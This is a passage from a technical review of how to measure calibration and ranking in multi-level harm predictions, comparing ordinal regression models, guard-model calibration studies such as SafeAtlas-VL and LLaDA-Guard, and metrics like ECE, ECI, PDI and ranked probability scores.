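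Edlinger and colleagues added this scenario while looking for settings that produce large errors, so the negative slope is a possible result, not a typical one. But even in their mildest multinomial scenario, where all predictors rose in equal steps, the cumulative model had a middle slope of 0.75. Equal steps satisfy proportional odds for adjacent categories but not for cumulative odds, and the adjacent-category model did well in that scenario. A designer who assumes one scale therefore also needs to choose an ordinal model whose proportional odds assumption fits the data.

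### Why a slope of 1 can hide the error

In all 20 scenarios, every model had intercepts of 0 and slopes of 1 on the check designed for its own type. For the cumulative model, this check refits a cumulative model with the original model's log-odds as the only predictor:

$$\log\frac{P(Y\ge k)}{P(Y<k)} = a_k + b\,(\hat\alpha_j + \hat\beta^{T}X)$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives another proportional-odds model, with weights $b\hat\beta$. The original weights were already the best among all proportional-odds models, so no other value of $b$ can improve on 1 in the same data, whether or not the odds are really proportional. On new data, the check can reveal overfitting, because weights that suited the old cases too closely will need shrinking. It can't reveal that the entire family of models is wrong, but the checks by category and by cut-off can, because they fit a separate slope for each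 category or cut-off.

Those checks can also miss errors that cancel out among cases with similar predictions. In the scenario with unevenly rising predictors, the stereotype model had slopes of 1.00 for every category and cut-off, although its probabilities had a root-mean-square error of 6.3 percentage points. The model roughly met the standard for moderate calibration, but its probabilities were wrong for groups of cases that the predictors could have distinguished. This is another reason to repeat the checks within subgroups, such as types of harm.

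### The reverse error and small samples

Multinomial regression also goes wrong when proportional odds hold exactly. With three equally common categories, its slope for the middle category was 1.38. But its probabilities were only slightly off, with root-mean-square errors of 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points across the nine scenarios with proportional odds. The cumulative model's errors ranged from 1.2 to 10.0 points in the 11 multinomial scenarios.

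The stronger argument for proportional odds is that fewer parameters mean less overfitting. To test this, Edlinger and colleagues fitted the models to 200 small data sets of 100 cases and 200 of 500 cases in each of seven main scenarios, then evaluated them on the large data sets. In the scenario with unevenly rising predictors, the average error with 100 cases was 10.5 points for multinomial regression and 11.0 for the cumulative model, so overfitting had removed nearly all of the multinomial model's advantage. With 500 cases, the errors were 4.5 and 8.2 points.

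Slopes are worst for rare categories. One scenario with proportional odds had a 70/25/5 per cent mix, close to the monitor's 80/15/5. With 100 cases, about five of them in the rarest category, the average slope for that category was 0.46 with multinomial regression and 0.83 with the cumulative model. With 500 cases, the slopes were 0.87 and 0.97.

Edlinger and colleagues generally recommend multinomial regression because they think the proportional-odds assumption probably often fails in medicine, and that making it wrongly does more harm than losing some efficiency. They suggest that researchers who cannot collect enough cases discuss whether a proportional-odds model is defensible or whether to wait for more data.

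### Coronary disease in five categories

The same team then compared the models on 4,888 patients with suspected coronary artery disease at a hospital in Innsbruck. No disease was found in 28% of them, 33% had a narrowing that did not obstruct the artery, 20% had disease in one vessel, 10% in two and 9% in three. With eleven predictors, the proportional-odds models needed 15 coefficients, the stereotype model 18 and the multinomial model 48. The table shows the calibration slopes for each category, after the team corrected them for overfitting by resampling the patients 200 times.

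| Category | Multinomial | Cumulative | Adjacent-category | Continuation-ratio | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.37 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Non-obstructive narrowing | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| One vessel | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Two vessels | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.03 |
| Three vessels | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

(The cumulative, adjacent-category and continuation-ratio columns assume proportional odds.)

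Discrimination again did not reveal the problem, because the corrected c statistics were all 0.693 or 0.694. The slopes specific to each model type were 0.98 or 0.99 for the three proportional-odds models, even where the table shows 0.60.

Age was one of the predictors that violated the proportional odds assumption. In a continuation-ratio model without this assumption, ten more years of age multiplied the odds of having any disease by about 2.1, but the odds of three-vessel rather than two-vessel disease by only about 1.06. Age is apparently a strong predictor of whether a patient has the disease but a weak predictor of how far it has spread.

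The cumulative model also showed the ceiling on middle categories. It never gave a patient more than a 39% probability of non-obstructive narrowing, while the multinomial model went up to 59%. The cumulative model's constants for the two cut-offs around that category were −7.23 and −8.90, a difference of 1.67, so the formula gives a maximum of tanh(1.67/4) = 0.39. All of these results come from the patients whose data were used to fit the models, so they show how well each type of model fits, not how well it would do at another hospital.

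### An AI guard with one risk variable

*SafeAtlas-VL* presents a guard model that uses a cumulative model with proportional odds. The guard judges images, users' requests about them and an assistant's responses, and its training data cover 15 harm categories and five ordered levels. For requests and responses, the levels come from three automated judges. Qwen3Guard answers "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", while GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 answer only "safe" or "unsafe", so there are 12 possible combinations. The developers put unanimous "safe" verdicts in the lowest level, unanimous "unsafe" verdicts in the highest, and the other ten combinations in the three levels between.

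The disputed combinations were placed according to how often items with each one were unsafe in two existing data sets with yes/no labels. After the grouping, the unsafe share of requests rose from 2.7% in the lowest level through 21.1%, 55.8% and 84.7% to 96.5% in the highest. The levels therefore rank items by how strongly the judges agree that they are unsafe, not by how much harm they could do. A mild insult that all three judges flag belongs in the top level, while a request for help with a dangerous pathogen belongs lower if it is worded so vaguely that the judges disagree.

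Human comparisons suggest that the levels partly track perceived risk. When annotators compared two items from different levels, they picked the higher-level one as riskier in 61.8% of pairs one level apart and 80.2% of pairs further apart. But "riskier" can mean either more likely to be harmful or more harmful, so a company that wanted to send the worst cases to a human reviewer could not assume that the top level contains them.

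The guard condenses each input into a single number $r$, its risk variable, and computes

$$P(\text{level}>k) = \sigma(r-\beta_k)$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability and the four thresholds $\beta_k$ are the same for every input. This is the cumulative model with $r$ in place of the weighted sum of predictors. On 5,000 held-out items, the version with 8 billion parameters chose the exact level 71.5% of the time and came within one level 96.6% of the time. On a separate sample of 600 items, it matched the level that human annotators chose most often in 59.8% of cases.

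These results measure accuracy. *SafeAtlas-VL* uses "calibration" to mean the step that assigns judge verdicts to levels, and it reports no calibration curve, slope or calibration error for the guard's probabilities. Those probabilities may not be extreme enough because of how the guard was trained, and its calibration slopes would then be above 1. To avoid overconfidence, the developers spread each label over neighbouring levels with a bell curve. By their formula, the training target for an item from the lowest level is 69% for that level and 29% for the next, while the target for an item from the middle level is only 53% for its own. A guard that reproduced these targets would never give any level more than 69%, yet this guard's top choice was right 71.5% of the time.

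### Does the clinical warning apply?

Edlinger and colleagues studied regressions with at most eleven predictors, not neural networks, so how their findings apply to networks can only be inferred from the formulas. Part of the problem probably disappears, because a network can compute $r$ from the entire conversation and give an insult more weight in some contexts than in others, whereas a regression gives it one fixed weight.

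The other problems remain because all the probabilities still depend on one number. The two conversations described earlier had probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and of 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. Both have a 0.30 probability of any harm, so a network with one risk variable must give them the same $r$ and therefore the same probability of severe harm. That probability cannot be right for both, even with a larger network or more data. The limit on the probabilities of middle levels also remains.

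The restriction may matter less in *SafeAtlas-VL* than in the monitor. Agreement that something is unsafe is close to a single quantity, whereas the severity of harm can depend on several things, such as how hostile a message is and whether it contains a workable plan. But the guard uses the same thresholds for all 15 harm categories and for images, requests and responses. The developers used a different procedure to set levels for images, and kept only those that two general-purpose models had rated alike. Of these images, 68% are in the lowest level, compared with 15% of requests and 19% of responses. The network can raise or lower $r$ for images as a group, but it cannot change the distances between thresholds. A tester should therefore check each cut-off separately for images, requests and responses, and for the larger harm categories.

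The same concern applies to other networks built this way. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (Dvora, Haba and Singer, 2026) describes several methods for training networks on ordered labels. One of them, CORAL, splits the task into one yes/no question per cut-off, using the same weights for each question and changing only a constant.

Restricting a large network to one ordered scale has little benefit. Separate outputs for five levels add very few parameters to a model with billions, so the clinical argument about overfitting matters little unless labelled cases are scarce. The guard's developers also tried a version that scored the five written labels separately, with no shared scale. Its average F1 score on 11 outside tests was 79.6 to 80.9 across three model sizes. The version with one risk variable scored 79.8 to 80.9 without smoothed labels and 80.4 to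 81.2 with them. Training on only the two extreme levels gave about 68, so most of the improvement came from using graded labels. F1 does not measure calibration, but these scores suggest that a developer could drop the single scale with little loss of accuracy.

Designers can also use the order of the levels without assuming one scale. Dvora and colleagues keep a separate output for each level and change the training penalty so that it is larger for distant mistakes than for near ones, and can be larger for underestimating severity than for overestimating it. They report lower error penalties and better calibration than other ordinal methods. But unequal penalties can bias the probabilities. Suppose there are only two levels, "none" and "severe", and the penalty weights are 1 for a missed severe case, 0.5 for a false alarm and 1 for the reward on a correct answer. If 10% of similar conversations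 are severe, their formula reaches its minimum at a predicted probability of 12.9%. A company that needs accurate probabilities would probably do better to train with equal penalties and apply the unequal ones when deciding which conversations to act on.

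## Calibration curves and single-number calibration errors

Calibration intercepts and slopes describe errors that follow a straight line on the log scale. A monitor could have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 but still predict too much harm in the middle of its range and too little at both ends. A calibration curve shows such errors because it can bend. A single-number calibration error summarizes the gaps between predictions and outcomes, which makes models easy to compare but can hide large errors in rare categories.

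### A curve for each category

For several exclusive categories, Edlinger and colleagues use a flexible version of the joint calibration model, which Van Hoorde and colleagues proposed. It replaces each slope with a smooth function:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=k)}{P(Y=1)} = a_k + \sum_{j=2}^{K} s_{kj}(L_j)$$

As before, $L_j$ is the log-ratio $\log(p_j/p_1)$ from the model's own predictions. Each $s_{kj}$ is a spline, a curve made of short pieces that join smoothly. If every spline were a straight line, this would be the joint model again.

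The company would convert the monitor's three probabilities for each conversation into two log-ratios and fit the model to the reference labels. The fitted model gives each conversation new probabilities of no harm, moderate harm and severe harm. Edlinger and colleagues call these observed proportions because they estimate how often reviewers choose each category when the monitor makes that prediction. The company would then draw one plot per category, with the monitor's prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed proportion on the vertical axis. Points below the diagonal show where the monitor overestimates the probability of that category. To make the plot for a severity cut-off, the company would add up the proportions for that level and every level above it.

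With a yes/no outcome, each predicted probability has a single observed proportion, so the points form a line. With three categories they usually form a scatter, because the observed proportion for severe harm depends on both log-ratios. For example, suppose the monitor predicts (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) for one conversation and (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) for another, so both have a 0.10 predicted probability of severe harm. If the monitor's only fault is a missing cross-slope, and the correct log-ratio for severe harm is $L_s + 0.3L_m$, the observed proportion of severe harm is 4.5% for the first conversation and 10% for the second. Both points are at 0.10 on the horizontal axis, but only the second is on the diagonal.

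A tester can show the scatter or draw a smooth line through it. The line is easier to read, but it averages over the spread. If half of the conversations with a prediction of 0.10 had an observed proportion of 5% and the other half had 15%, the line would fall exactly on the diagonal at that prediction.

A simpler method takes the yes/no calibration model for one category and replaces its slope with a spline. Edlinger and colleagues note that it ignores the other categories and so cannot produce the scatter, but may approximate the smoothed line. It is probably the better choice for the monitor. The full model needs four splines with three coefficients each, which would mean 14 parameters with the intercepts. With only 50 severe cases in the validation set, many of the bends in the full model's curve would be noise.

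### The estimated calibration index

The estimated calibration index (ECI) summarises the scatter in one number. It takes the squared gap between each predicted probability $p_{ik}$ and observed proportion $o_{ik}$, for every case $i$ and category $k$, and averages over the $N$ cases. The original version simplifies to

$$\text{ECI} = \frac{50}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik}-o_{ik})^2$$

The factor of 50 makes the scale run from 0 to 100. A score of 100 would require the model to be certain of one category every time while another category always occurred. Edlinger and colleagues consider this scaling extreme and use a different one:

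$$\text{rescaled ECI} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{k}(p_{ik}-o_{ik})^2}{\sum_{i}\sum_{k}(p_{ik}-\bar{y}_k)^2}$$

Here $\bar{y}_k$ is the overall share of cases in category $k$. The rescaled index is 0 when the predictions match the observed proportions and 1 when they carry no information about the outcome.

The choice of scale can change whether a monitor looks well calibrated. Suppose a second monitor gives every conversation probabilities of 0.90 for no harm, 0.08 for moderate harm and 0.02 for severe harm, and the true frequencies are 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. Severe harm is four times as common as predicted, so a company that prepared for 20 severe conversations per 1,000 would get 80. The original ECI is 50 × (0.06² + 0.06²) = 0.36 out of 100, which looks almost perfect. The rescaled ECI is 1, because the observed proportions for every conversation equal the overall shares.

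The rescaled version can exceed 1 if cases with higher predictions have the outcome less often, and it is undefined for a monitor that always predicts exactly the right overall shares, since both sums are then zero. Both versions measure gaps in percentage points, so a gap between 2% and 8% counts the same as one between 50% and 56%, although the first is far more serious for a company that must staff a review team for severe harm.

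### Three forms of expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers mostly use the expected calibration error (ECE). The usual form looks only at the category with the highest probability. The tester sorts cases into bins by that probability, called the confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy, the share of cases for which the top category was right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

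Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$. The second monitor's top category is always "no harm", with a confidence of 0.90, and it is correct 90% of the time, so the top-category ECE is zero. The ECE for safe versus unsafe would also be zero, because the monitor's combined probability of harm is 0.10 and 10% of conversations are harmful.

A second form checks every category. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) defines the ECE for one category by treating that category as "yes" and all others as "no", and the classwise ECE as the average of these values over all categories. The third form compares the whole predicted distribution with the observed distribution of categories among cases that received the same prediction. The table gives all these measures for the second monitor.

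| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Top-category ECE | gap for "no harm" | 0 |
| ECE for moderate harm | 0.08 against 0.02 | 0.06 |
| ECE for severe harm | 0.02 against 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Classwise ECE | (0 + 0.06 + 0.06)/3 | 0.04 |
| Whole-distribution ECE | 0 + 0.06 + 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Original ECI | 50 × (0.06² + 0.06²) | 0.36 (of 100) |
| Rescaled ECI | 0.0072/0.0072 | 1 |

Adding categories with no calibration error lowers the classwise average. If the monitor had ten categories but only the same two errors, its classwise ECE would be 0.012. A tester who cares about severe harm should therefore report the calibration error for that category separately.

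Even a classwise ECE of zero doesn't guarantee that the full distribution is right. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validation for image analysis, gives an example with three categories where the predictions are the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the six are equally common, the top-category and classwise errors are both zero. But the second category never occurs when the model predicts (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and occurs 20% of the time when it predicts (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). These two rates average to the predicted 10%. A smoothed calibration curve wouldn't show this either, but the scatter would.

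The whole-distribution form catches such errors but needs enormous amounts of data. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) reports that researchers almost never use it. A grid with steps of 0.1 divides the possible predictions for three categories into 100 cells, which leaves an average of ten conversations per cell in the monitor's validation set. Five categories would require 10,000 cells.

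The top-category form has another weakness, even for safe/unsafe verdicts: it pools cases with the same confidence regardless of which category the model named. Suppose a guard calls 900 messages safe and 100 unsafe, each with a confidence of 0.90. If 855 of the safe verdicts and 45 of the unsafe ones are correct, its overall accuracy is 90% and its ECE is zero. Yet more than half of its alarms are false, and its average predicted probability of harm is 18%, twice the actual 9%. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes a version that also separates cases by the category named, which gives 0.09 here.

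Binning can also hide errors in the predicted probabilities of rare harms. With 15 bins of equal width, a common choice, the lowest bin covers every probability up to 6.7%. Suppose a monitor gives half of all conversations a 1% probability of severe harm and the other half 5%, but severe harm actually occurs in 5% of the first half and 1% of the second. All the predictions fall in the lowest bin, where the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 3%, so the ECE for severe harm is zero even though the calibration slope is −1.

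### Why small samples exaggerate miscalibration

All these summaries tend to be too high in a finite sample. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, chance will put observed frequencies slightly above some predictions and slightly below others. The summaries use the absolute or squared gaps, so these deviations add up instead of cancelling.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this "folding", because taking absolute values folds the negative half of the sampling distribution onto the positive half. In one of their examples, one point on the curve has a true gap of 0.010 but an expected estimate of 0.025, while another has a true gap of 0.045 and an expected estimate of 0.047. The distortion is largest when the true gap is small compared with the standard error of its estimate. If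 the true gap is zero, the expected absolute value of the estimate is about 0.80 standard errors.

This makes comparisons between groups of different sizes unfair. Suppose 5% of conversations are severe in every language and the monitor always predicts exactly 5%. The expected gap is about 0.5 percentage points for a language with 1,000 conversations and 1.7 points for one with 100. The company might conclude that its monitor works worse in the rarer language when the only difference is the sample size.

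The correction published in November 2026 needs only the calibration curve and its standard error at each point. Sadatsafavi and colleagues apply it mainly to the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average absolute gap between the predictions and a smoothed calibration curve. Their most successful version, called Global Inversion, assumes that the true gaps equal the observed gaps multiplied by one factor $k$ between 0 and 1. It finds the $k$ for which noise would turn the shrunken gaps back into the observed average:

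$$\sum_{i}\mu(k|\hat{e}_i|,\hat{\sigma}_i)=\sum_{i}|\hat{e}_i|$$

Here $\hat{e}_i$ is the observed gap for case $i$, $\hat{\sigma}_i$ is its standard error, and $\mu(e,\sigma)$ is the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean $e$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The corrected ICI is $k$ times the raw one, and $k$ is 0 if the raw value is no larger than noise alone would produce. A simpler "plug-in" method treats the observed gaps as the true ones, calculates how much noise would add to their average absolute value, and subtracts that amount from the raw ICI. This method corrects too little where the bias is largest.

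The team tested the methods on data from 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 7.0% died within 30 days. They built a model on 8,830 patients and validated it on samples of different sizes drawn from the rest, repeating the procedure 100 times.

| Patients in validation sample | Raw ICI (per thousand) | Corrected ICI (per thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| 2,000 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| 8,000 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
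| 32,000 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The models are the same in every row, so the fall in the raw ICI is due entirely to bias. With 500 patients, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a raw ICI of about 12.0. The monitor's 1,000 conversations, 5% of which involve severe harm, would probably produce a similar bias.

In simulations where the true ICI was zero, Global Inversion cut the average estimate from 24.5 to 8.3 per thousand with one common smoothing method. For miscalibrated models, it cut the average bias from 8.7 to 2.4, but the typical size of the error barely changed (12.7 against 12.4). Reducing the bias adds some noise, so a single corrected estimate can still be far from the true value.

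Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested only yes/no outcomes and leave ordinal ones to future studies. The ECI should be easier to correct than the ICI in one respect, because the bias in a squared gap is the squared standard error, which a tester could subtract from each squared gap before averaging. The standard errors would have to come from the flexible multinomial model, and with 50 severe cases they might be unreliable.

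### Errors that do not reward distorted probabilities

Noise also gives developers an incentive to make predictions less informative. Suppose one monitor gives every conversation a 5% probability of severe harm, and another correctly gives half of them 1% and the other half 9%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is more useful. But in a sample of 1,000 conversations, with one bin for each predicted value, the expected ECE for severe harm is about 0.55 percentage points for the first monitor and 0.69 for the second. The first scores better because all its cases fall in one large bin, which has less noise.

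Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, call an error measure truthful if a model gets its lowest expected error by reporting the true probabilities. Their measure for one category adds up the differences between prediction and outcome within each bin, squares the sum, and divides the total over all bins by $N^2$:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in b}(p_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2$$

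Here $y_i$ is 1 if case $i$ belongs to the category and 0 otherwise. The expected value is the sum of a term that depends on how far the predictions are from the true probabilities and a noise term that the predictions cannot affect, so distorting the predictions never lowers it. The expected errors for the two monitors are 47.5 and 45.9 per million, and the more informative one has the lower error. The classwise version averages this measure over all categories. The top-category version needs an extra term, the error rate divided by $N$, because a model could otherwise improve its score by changing which category it predicts.

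Lu and colleagues tested image classifiers and found that changing only the number of bins, for instance from 2,000 to 5, could reverse the models' ranking by ordinary top-category error. Rankings by the truthful errors were much more stable.

These measures are better for comparing models than for judging a single model. Even a perfectly calibrated monitor scores above zero, and the score falls as the sample grows, so it cannot be read as an average gap. The guarantee about rankings also requires models that are already close to calibrated. Lu and colleagues warn that language models may not meet this condition after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and most guard models are instruction-tuned.

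### Evidence on guard models

Liu and colleagues carried out the first broad test in 2024, with nine guard models and 12 public benchmarks. They measured top-category ECE for safe/unsafe verdicts, using 15 bins. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. Most guards were overconfident. For Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most predictions on one benchmark had confidence above 90%. Jailbreaks, inputs designed to get past safety measures, generally worsened calibration for prompts.

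The averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Two of the seven prompt sets contain only unsafe items, so even a guard that correctly labels every item unsafe has some calibration error on them unless it gives each item a probability of 1. A guard that gave each item a 0.70 probability of harm would have an ECE of 30% on these sets, even if it were perfectly calibrated in ordinary traffic. Without the two sets, WildGuard's average rises to 18.1%, and the permissive version of Aegis-Guard has the lowest average, at 15.5%.

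Some of the comparisons also rest on few cases. Liu and colleagues split 540 responses by the chatbot that wrote them, into groups of 33 to 69, to see whether guards were equally reliable for different chatbots. On 33 responses, a perfectly calibrated guard with 80% accuracy would have an expected ECE of about 5.6% if all its predictions fell in one bin, and more if they were spread over several. Part of the variation they found between chatbots is therefore probably noise.

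They also tried three simple corrections that leave the guard itself unchanged:

- Temperature scaling divides all the label scores by one constant. With a constant chosen on a single small benchmark, it lowered the average ECE for responses in eight of nine guards but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%.
- Contextual calibration adjusts for the guard's verdict on an empty input, here a single space. It helped five of six guards on prompts, mostly by a little, but raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%.
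- Batch calibration adjusts for the guard's average verdict over the test set. It made all six guards worse on prompts, perhaps because the share of unsafe items varies so much between benchmarks.

No correction brought any guard's average below 11.4%. Fitting the correction to data from the same source as the prompts helped more. On prompts from the WildGuardMix benchmark, the borrowed constant lowered Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while a constant fitted to 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data lowered it to 19.9%.

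*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, September 2026) presented LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how probable a text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, rather than predicting a label from the text. It uses the difference between the two log-probabilities as the log-odds of harm, which assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Across seven datasets, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of 13 guards, at 8.75%, followed by Llama Guard 3 at 9.51% and WildGuard at 10.91%. The largest Qwen3Guard model had 13.84%.

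LLaDA-Guard's lead is modest. It had the lowest average ECE because it did fairly well on most of the seven datasets, but it ranked first on only one. Without PHTest, which contains only harmless prompts, LLaDA-Guard still has the lowest average at 7.7%, followed by WildGuard at 8.8%. Lek and colleagues also counted wrong verdicts with a confidence above 90%, and LLaDA-Guard made few of these compared with Qwen3Guard.

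The two studies got very different results for the combinations of guard and dataset that they share, so the fall from 14.4% to 8.75% is not reliable evidence of two years of progress.

| Guard and dataset | Liu and colleagues | Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, OpenAI Moderation | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, ToxicChat | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, XSTest | 13.9% | 7.7% |
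| WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| WildGuard, ToxicChat | 19.8% | 8.0% |
| WildGuard, XSTest | 5.0% | 3.3% |

The guard models did not change between the studies, so the differences must come from how each team ran them or calculated the error. The teams may have used different bins or instructions, or extracted the probabilities differently. ECE figures for guard models are therefore comparable only within a study.

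### Checks that these studies leave out

Both studies reduce every dataset to safe and unsafe and report ECE, which doesn't show whether probabilities are too high or too low. In Lek and colleagues' results, Llama Guard 3 has an ECE of 26.6% on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses, and WildGuard has 23.8% on PHTest, but the two models probably erred in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 missed 46.0% of the unsafe responses in BeaverTails and wrongly flagged only 4.0% of the safe ones, which suggests that its probabilities of harm were too low. Every prompt in PHTest is harmless, so WildGuard's probabilities of harm can only have been too high. A calibration intercept for "unsafe" would show the direction of the error on any dataset that contains both safe and unsafe items.

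A calibration slope would show whether a guard's probabilities are too extreme throughout their range. This matters most near certainty, where guards make most of their predictions. With 15 equal-width bins, all confidences above 93.3% fall in the same bin, even though 94% confidence that a message is safe implies that 60 in 1,000 such messages are harmful, while 99.9% implies one in 1,000. A slope reflects this difference because it uses the log-odds scale, where the two predictions are far apart, at 2.75 and 6.91.

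Both studies merge the harms before measuring anything, so neither can detect whether a guard confuses one harm with another. Some of the data for testing each harm separately already exist. The OpenAI Moderation dataset has 1,680 prompts with separate yes/no labels for eight categories, and BeaverTails covers 14 categories. If a guard gives a probability for each category, a tester could draw a calibration curve for every harm that the guard and the dataset define in the same way. Testing severity requires new labels, because "safe" and "unsafe" cannot show whether a guard predicts 20 severe cases per 1,000 when there are actually 80.

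## Ranking, overall accuracy and the value of decisions

A monitor can be well calibrated and still not be useful, so a tester also needs to know how well it separates the categories, how close its predictions come to the reference labels overall, and whether acting on the predictions works better than treating every conversation alike.

### Measures of ranking

The polytomous discrimination index (PDI) extends the c statistic to several categories at once. The tester takes one conversation from each category and asks, for each category, whether the conversation that belongs to it has the highest predicted probability of it. Suppose the monitor gives three conversations these probabilities:

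| Reference label | No harm | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Severe | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The harmless conversation has the highest no-harm probability and the severe one has the highest severe-harm probability. But the severe conversation also has the highest moderate-harm probability, so the monitor gets two out of three right. The PDI averages this result over every possible set of one harmless, one moderate and one severe conversation, and the validation data contain 800 × 150 × 50 = 6 million such sets. With $K$ categories, guessing scores $1/K$ and perfect separation scores 1.

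*Efficient Variance Estimation for the Polytomous Discrimination Index* (Feng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides a fast way to calculate a confidence interval for the PDI. In its example with eight cases, the three categories score 0.43, 0.86 and 0.92, which gives a PDI of 0.736 (95% confidence interval 0.626 to 0.846). That interval is probably too narrow, because the formula estimates uncertainty from how much results vary between cases in the same category. The first category has only one case, so it adds nothing to the estimated uncertainty. In simulations with category sizes from 100 to 500, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. The monitor's 50 severe cases are fewer than the smallest category in those simulations.

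A PDI looks low to anyone used to ordinary c statistics, because each case has to rank above several others at once. *Polytomous diagnosis of ovarian tumors as benign, borderline, primary invasive or metastatic* reports values of 0.64 to 0.69 on 312 test patients, where guessing would score 0.25. Yet the best models' lowest c statistic for any pair of tumour types was 0.73. The PDI ignores the order of the categories, so confusing severe harm with no harm counts the same as confusing it with moderate harm.

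Pairwise c statistics compare two categories at a time. Van Calster and colleagues calculate them from the conditional risk, the probability of one category given that the case belongs to one of the two. Suppose the monitor gives a severe conversation probabilities of 0.70 for no harm, 0.10 for moderate harm and 0.20 for severe harm, and gives a moderate conversation 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The moderate conversation has the higher probability of severe harm, but the conditional risk of severe harm is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67 for the severe conversation and 0.30/0.90 = 0.33 for the moderate one, so the monitor ranks this pair correctly. Pairwise statistics show which categories the monitor confuses, but each one ignores all the other categories. In this example, the severe conversation's 70% probability of no harm does not lower the statistic.

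For ordered levels, Edlinger and colleagues reduce each prediction to one number, such as the expected level, and then average the pairwise c statistics. If no harm is 1, moderate harm is 2 and severe harm is 3, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 have an expected level of 1.4. Guessing gives an ordinal c statistic of 0.5, whatever the number of levels. The statistic ignores how the probability is spread across the levels. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.00 and 0.20 also have an expected level of 1.4, although the probability of severe harm is twice as high.

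Other ordinal measures weight the pairs differently. In *AutoScore-Ordinal*, Saffari, Ning and colleagues (2022) predicted the outcomes of 445,989 hospital admissions. Patients were alive and not readmitted within 30 days in 80.7% of cases, were readmitted in 12.5% and died in 6.8%, which is close to the monitor's mix of labels. One of their models had an average c statistic of 0.758 over the two severity cut-offs, but only 0.737 on the generalised c-index, which pools all pairs of cases. In the monitor's validation set, 72% of the pairs with different labels would contain a harmless and a moderate case, and only 4% a moderate and a severe one. A monitor could therefore do well on the pooled index even if it hardly separated moderate from severe harm.

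### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

All these measures depend on the order of the predictions, so they can miss large errors in the probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* tests ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The c statistic was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted.

The same can happen with several categories. Suppose a faulty update replaces each of the monitor's probabilities with one tenth of its value plus 0.30, so that 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.37, 0.32 and 0.31. The order within each category stays the same, and so does the order of the expected levels. The PDI and the ordinal c statistic don't change at all, yet the average predicted probability of severe harm is now about 30%, against an observed 5%. (Changes that treat the categories differently can alter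 the rankings too.)

### Scores for the whole prediction

Like truthful calibration errors, proper scores have their best expected value when the model reports the true probabilities, but they reflect ranking as well as calibration. Three are common for several categories, and lower is better for each:

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-y_k)^2 \qquad \text{log score}=-\log p_{\text{true}} \qquad \text{RPS}=\sum_{k=2}^{K}(v_k-z_k)^2$$

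Here $y_k$ is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others, and $p_{\text{true}}$ is the predicted probability of the category that occurred. The ranked probability score (RPS) uses the severity cut-offs, where $v_k$ is the predicted probability of reaching level $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if the case reached that level and 0 if not. Some versions divide the sum by $K-1$. The tester averages each score over all cases.

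Suppose that reviewers label a conversation "severe", and that monitors A and B made these predictions:

| Monitor | Prediction (none, moderate, severe) | Brier | Log score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

The Brier and log scores are the same for both monitors because they don't depend on the order of the levels. A has the better RPS because it put most of the remaining probability on the neighbouring level. At the "severe" cut-off both monitors have a squared error of 0.6² = 0.36, but at the "any harm" cut-off A's is 0.1² = 0.01 and B's is 0.5² = 0.25.

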